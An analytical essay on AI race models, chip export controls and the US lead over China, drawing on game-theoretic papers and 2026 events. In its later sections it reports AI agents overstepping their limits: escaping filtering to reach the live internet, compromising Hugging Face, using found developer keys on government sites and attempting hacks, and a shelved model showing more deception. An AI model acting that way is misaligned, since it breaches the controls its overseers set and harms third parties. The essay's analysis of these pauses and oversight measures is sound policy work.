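*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

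Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must set its own safety at *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which gives

*s* = Δ / *e*

A lead of at least *e* lets the leader take every precaution. With a smaller lead, its safety falls in proportion.

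If the six-month programme in the nine-month example counts as full safety, six months of lead equal one unit of skill in the model. A nine-month lead is then 1.5 units, and the leader can be fully safe at any level of enmity. Exports that cut the lead to five months reduce it to 0.83 units. At maximum enmity, the leader then cuts its safety to 0.83, and the probability of disaster rises from zero to 17%. If enmity is 0.83 or lower, a five-month lead is still enough for full safety, because the rival would rather lose than take the risks needed to win. The 17% is probably too high for real AI, because the model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions.

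The formula also implies that lengthening the lead by a tenth while raising enmity by a tenth makes the leader no safer, unless the leader was already taking every precaution. Chip controls could plausibly do both. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust and sharing technology, which Amodei would do only within his coalition.

In the same model, more information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if no team knows anyone's skill, even its own; 33% if each team knows only its own; and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams that know no one's skill, it is 60% instead of zero. This is a reason to worry about competition among American companies as well as with China.

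### When luck helps to decide the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the assumptions for a race between two states but let the weaker one win by luck. The probability that state 1 wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *k* is a state's skill minus its safety, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If the leader's score is 0.5 higher, it wins 62% of the time at *m* = 1 and 95% of the time at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety returns to Δ / *e*.

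Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that small differences between the states settle the outcome. Each state then has a strong reason to give up safety for a slight advantage. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so both states choose to be safe. A lead therefore matters most for safety in a decisive race. AI may be moving towards one, since developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more compute.

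The effect of information on risk also depends on decisiveness (*m*). In a case Emery-Xu and colleagues examined, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the race was riskier when the states knew each other's skill than when each knew only its own if *m* was above 6, and safer if *m* was below 6.

A leader also has to know that it is ahead before it can use its lead for safety. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this episode to show how secrecy can make an unequal race dangerous, and the 1957 space race to show how openness can make a close race dangerous. These examples illustrate their model but don't test it. Still, the examples suggest that independent tests of Chinese and American models would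 calm a leader with a long lead and might alarm one with a short lead.

In another version of the model, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more. This version fits AI better because a developer that comes second will still build its model. The leader can be careful only with its own systems, so the strategy also depends on defences that work against systems built by others.

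### When the laggard gambles

Both of these models end after a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that can each, in every period, deploy the most powerful version of a technology they know how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait until they understand the technology better. A state's knowledge has three levels and may rise by one at the end of each period. At the top level it can deploy without any risk of disaster, and it wins. A disaster is worse for both sides than losing.

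In one of the draft's worked cases, each state has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level, enmity is 0.3, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. Suppose one state is at level two, the other is at level one, and the most powerful version carries a 25% risk. Both then wait while the gap lasts. The race ends safely if the leader reaches level three first, but if the laggard draws level, both deploy the weaker version. These rules imply an overall risk of disaster of about 4% from the unequal position and 9% once the two are level. In this case a lead is worth protecting, because chips that let the laggard catch up would more than double the risk.

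The same case shows how safety work can backfire. If research cut the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 16%, both states would find it worth deploying at once, and the overall risk would rise from about 4% to 17%. Stafford and colleagues found that safety improvements reliably reduce the overall risk only once the technology is fairly safe. A leader that uses its lead to add modest safeguards and then releases a much more powerful model could raise the overall risk in the same way.

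When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, a lead makes AI development less safe. The laggard sees that it will probably lose if it plays safe but might win if it cuts corners, so it gambles. The leader may then also take more risks, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it has a fair chance of winning without gambling, and the risk to both falls.

Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if someone might catch them, and those far behind give up. Runners a little way behind are the dangerous ones, because they can win only by cheating. In Armstrong's model, a close race is always the most dangerous, because the teams choose once and a rival just behind can win by giving up a little safety. If states can wait and learn, a state that is level with its rival has another way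 to win.

The two models therefore give different advice about a moderate lead. In Armstrong's, every month that controls add makes the leader safer until it can take every precaution. In Stafford's, extra months can increase the danger if they turn a close competitor into a desperate one, and they reduce it only if the laggard falls so far behind that it gives up. China is four to eight months behind and has strong developers of its own, so it looks more like a laggard still trying to catch up than one that has given up. If enmity is high, adding a few months to that gap might raise the risk, while the 24-month lead that Anthropic wants might lower it. The draft's three levels of knowledge are too crude to show where between those two gaps the danger would peak.

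## Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Plans that rely on a careful leader assume it would give up some of its lead if its models became dangerous. American developers faced that choice several times in 2026, and they stopped training or held models back. But the two halts in training lasted only weeks, and each came after AI agents had already escaped their restrictions.

### What developers gave up in 2026

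| Step | Length | Stated reason | Mention of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts part of its training, summer | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | An attack by its own agents, and a new model's hacking skill | None |
| OpenAI halts training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached the live internet | In November, "a real competitive cost" |
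| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Poor results in alignment tests | None in the reported reasons |
| Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to selected partners | From April | Its hacking skill | A later Anthropic paper on competition with China cites it |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, explains why the company halted some of its training that summer. Its agents had compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the level of hacking skill that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research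 systems and monitor more of its training. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not name any rival or mention China.

The new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. Even if all of OpenAI's work needed 20% more compute, the company would lose less than a month of its lead, assuming compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold each year.

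OpenAI's September halt began during a training run when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run, then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested the repair. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

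The two halts add up to about 25 days. The real delay was longer, because OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. But 25 days is only about a fifth of a four-month lead, and less than half of the two months that exports up to the main cap would remove. Chip sales on that scale would still leave a lead long enough for halts of this length. The remaining lead could be too short for a six-month safety programme, but neither company stopped training for nearly that long.

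Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a Moveable Feed newsletter article, calls this one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model.

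Shelving a release uses up less of a lead than halting training. The company loses sales, but it can keep training the next model. OpenAI had a successor on sale within two months of the shelved model's planned release date.

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before a Chinese open model reportedly matched the model's skill at building exploits. Anthropic gave up revenue from its strongest model but kept releasing others. Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had at many points sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Mythos restriction fits that description, though it delayed customers' access more than research.

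### A proposal for agreed limits

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer could responsibly keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). At a staff meeting that week, chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause that would include rival companies. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) noted that getting competitors to agree might be difficult.

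OpenAI made a more detailed proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

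Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared metric. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 in this example. Lower is better for both.

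Pachocki had already published OpenAI's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw problems with using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. He thought developers could game the measure and would respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning.

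A limit on loss can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those scores come from Epoch AI's index, on which the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, a developer could have made about a year and a half of progress while staying within a limit on loss. Developers could also use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods, then advance quickly when the limit rose.

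### Rivals outside the agreement

OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. But Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In its wider policy plans, OpenAI promised to work on voluntary standards with or without government support, and to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

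Kaplan criticizes the measure. Amodei gives Anthropic's position on outsiders. He wants to slow AI development but not stop it, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping US export controls.

If Chinese developers stay out of an agreement, the American lead limits how long it can hold. Suppose American developers reach the first limit in January and wait there, while a Chinese developer six months behind keeps going. The Chinese developer reaches the limit in July, and every month of waiting after that puts the Americans further behind. If exports have shortened the lead by two months, the Chinese developer reaches it in May.

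This may overstate how quickly the outsider would catch up, since Chinese developers rely partly on distillation. If the leaders stopped releasing stronger models, the followers would have less to copy as they neared the limit and would have to find more of the remaining improvements themselves.

### A lead can pay for more speed

President Trump takes America's lead as a reason not to slow down. Condon reported that after OpenAI's September halt, Trump told journalists that people calling for restraint wanted to "stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". He added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". If other leaders reason this way, a longer lead won't make them any more careful.

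The companies that ask for a slower pace are also getting faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI reported in September that AI was speeding up its work too, while Pachocki hoped for an industry slowdown.

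Amodei thinks a leading company has more power to pull competitors towards good safety practices, but he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Amodei also wants legislation that sets speed limits, to keep AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving themselves.

A company that speeds up now can use the larger lead to pause later. Suppose it is six months ahead and doubles its pace for six months while its rival continues as before. It could then stop for twelve months, instead of six, before the rival caught up. But it would also have built a year's worth of models in six months, giving its safety researchers half as long to prepare for them. The extra lead helps only if the company recognises the danger and stops in time. In 2026 OpenAI stopped after its agents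 had already done something they should not have.

### Racing at the expense of safeguards

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues against the belief that a country should drop safety rules to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters, as he describes them, value every month of extra speed above any reduction in risk from oversight. He takes the national-security goal as given and asks whether deregulation serves it.

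His argument has three parts:

- The lead doesn't last. By the figures he uses, the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Safety rules don't slow companies much. Clear rules reduce legal uncertainty, and studies of environmental regulation generally find small effects on competitiveness.
- Deregulation makes countries less secure. It gives adversaries tools for disinformation and cyberattacks, later makes biological weapons easier to build, and finally encourages countries to deploy AI they can't control.

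A narrowing gap in test scores is weak evidence that the lead is vanishing. But the lead of four to eight months that testers measured in 2026 fits Abiri's broader claim that AI advantages last months, not years. A country that gave up permanent safeguards for such a short lead would be making a bad trade.

OpenAI's stricter controls in 2026 took substantial engineering work and delayed its research, which counts partly against his view of the burden of safety rules. But it may be better to compare that burden with the harm from an accident, since the company introduced the controls after one.

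Abiri's case applies only partly to Amodei's plan. Chip controls can lengthen a lead without weakening safety rules at home, and Amodei wants both the controls and stricter rules. The danger is that officials who justify chip controls by the need to win can use the same argument against regulation. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that without it the United States would lose the race to China. Congress did not pass the ban.

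### When a lead invites sabotage

A rival that cannot catch up might try to slow the leader down by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments are already close to this position (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. In either case, the threatened state might corrupt training runs through covert operations, launch cyberattacks, or bomb data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They point out that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

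On this view, a 24-month lead would be more dangerous than a six-month one, because Beijing would have more to fear and less hope of catching up. That is a reason to allow some chip sales, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend free trade in chips. They want governments to know where every advanced chip is and to keep these chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

A leader that uses its lead to slow down poses less of a threat than one that seeks dominance. But the rival must be able to see the slowdown, which gives the leader a reason to accept outside inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more openness about data centres for this purpose. They doubt that a voluntary pause by companies can change how governments behave, so OpenAI's proposal would not satisfy them without government support.

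Their account of what Beijing would do rests on an imperfect analogy with nuclear weapons. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI site, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a ninth of the 13 million assumed earlier for the United States. By the same formula as before, losing all of them would cut the national lead by about two weeks, though the company that owned the site would lose far more time. A government would be risking war for very little by attacking the site, unless it could also reach many others at once or damage the one training run that mattered.

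### A country's lead and a company's lead

Export controls lengthen the American lead over China, but they don't put a careful American developer further ahead of a careless one, because both can buy the chips that China cannot.

Compute also spreads between rivals within the United States. Google designs its own AI chips and uses them to develop Gemini, but it also supplies them to Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Gemini. Nesov noted on an online forum that a gigawatt-scale expansion of Google's Ironwood chips in 2026 would be available to both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google earns money and its competitor gets compute, much as when Nvidia sells chips to China. Whichever company is more careful, the sale makes it harder for Google to pull far ahead of Anthropic, and a ban on exports to China would not change that.

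Suppose a careful American developer is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it pauses development on its own to work on safety, it loses first place after a month. Chip exports that cut its lead over China from six months to four wouldn't change this, because its lead over the American competitor limits how long it can pause.

In August, while OpenAI was halting part of its training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Altman's interest in a joint pause, and his argument that cautious developers need shared rules, make sense for a company in that position.

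The national lead becomes useful once a rule binds all American developers. If the government required them to stop together, none would gain on another, and they could use most of the six months. The four-month lead would allow a shorter halt. So the safety argument for chip controls is much stronger with domestic rules. Amodei has proposed such rules, but Trump has said he does not want them.

### Could chips buy an agreement?

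An agreement with China to pause together would also give the leader more time, since China wouldn't be catching up. People disagree about whether withholding chips makes such an agreement more likely. Anthropic thinks a large lead would help talks on safety, but Beijing could see an agreement made while China is behind as a way of keeping it there for good. The newsletter post *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI.

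Chinese distrust also extends to the companies proposing restraint. In June Anthropic called on major developers to slow down or temporarily pause. Researchers at Fudan University noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Observers had linked the safety warning to the share sale.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers while Washington was still withholding Blackwell chips, which is some evidence that export controls and cooperation can coexist. Amodei praised the two governments' plan for a hotline to report incidents. But neither step requires China to accept a limit on its AI, so they don't show what Beijing would want in return for accepting one.

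The United States could offer to sell chips if China allows checks on how it uses them. The chips might report their location, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for export control, or Chinese data centres might admit inspectors. China would get compute it lacks, and the United States would get information about Chinese AI that its intelligence agencies struggle to collect.

The checks would cover only part of China's compute. In the earlier example, exports up to the main cap gave China 2.58 million H200-equivalents at the end of the year, and the new American chips made up about a third of that. Selling the full 2.3 million would raise their share to 58%. It would also leave the American advantage at 10 to 1 instead of 15 to 1 if American compute triples to 39 million H100-equivalents over the year, as the example assumes. China could train its most sensitive models on chips the checks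 did not cover. A useful agreement would therefore have to include Huawei's chips and those already installed.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of how it is being used. A chip in a commercial data centre could be answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of how many chips worked together and for how long. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, and they would be wary of any chip that could supply such records. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location. That could make Washington's offer less attractive, because the tracking would be added before Beijing had agreed to anything.

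H200s may not be worth much to Beijing either, since it held most of them back in 2026. It would probably value high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines more, but these would remove the limits that keep Huawei from making enough good chips. The seller would give up years of advantage for promises the buyer could later break. Delivering chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection, would reduce that risk. Finished chips suit this arrangement better than machines, which can go on producing chips.

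### Chinese safety practice and open models

The case for an American lead also depends on whether Chinese developers would be less careful. Few of them publish safety tests, and a DeepSeek model was far easier to jailbreak than American ones, but neither fact shows whether a Chinese company would halt training after an accident.

Many of the known accidents of 2026 happened in the United States. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. Condon reported that agents used developer keys they had found to collect data, all of it public, from the Department of Education. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites. OpenAI did not confirm Transluce's report.

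OpenAI disclosed some of these cases, and others became public because outsiders were looking for them. If Chinese developers publish little, a lack of similar reports from China could mean fewer accidents or less disclosure. The evidence that American developers are more open about their failures is stronger than the evidence that they have fewer of them.

Misuse of open models is a problem even if the American lead holds. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that unsecured and open models could help terrorists make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. A developer can't withdraw a published model or monitor its use. When Chinese developers publish models four to eight months behind the American frontier, criminals everywhere get the frontier models' abilities after the same delay.

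Chip controls can lengthen the delay before open models catch up by slowing their training. They do little once a model is released, because an attacker needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. The leader's best response is to give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A complete halt in development would work against this, since open models would keep improving while defenders waited for better tools. If the leader is six months ahead and stops for six months, attackers using open models catch up with defenders using the best American ones.
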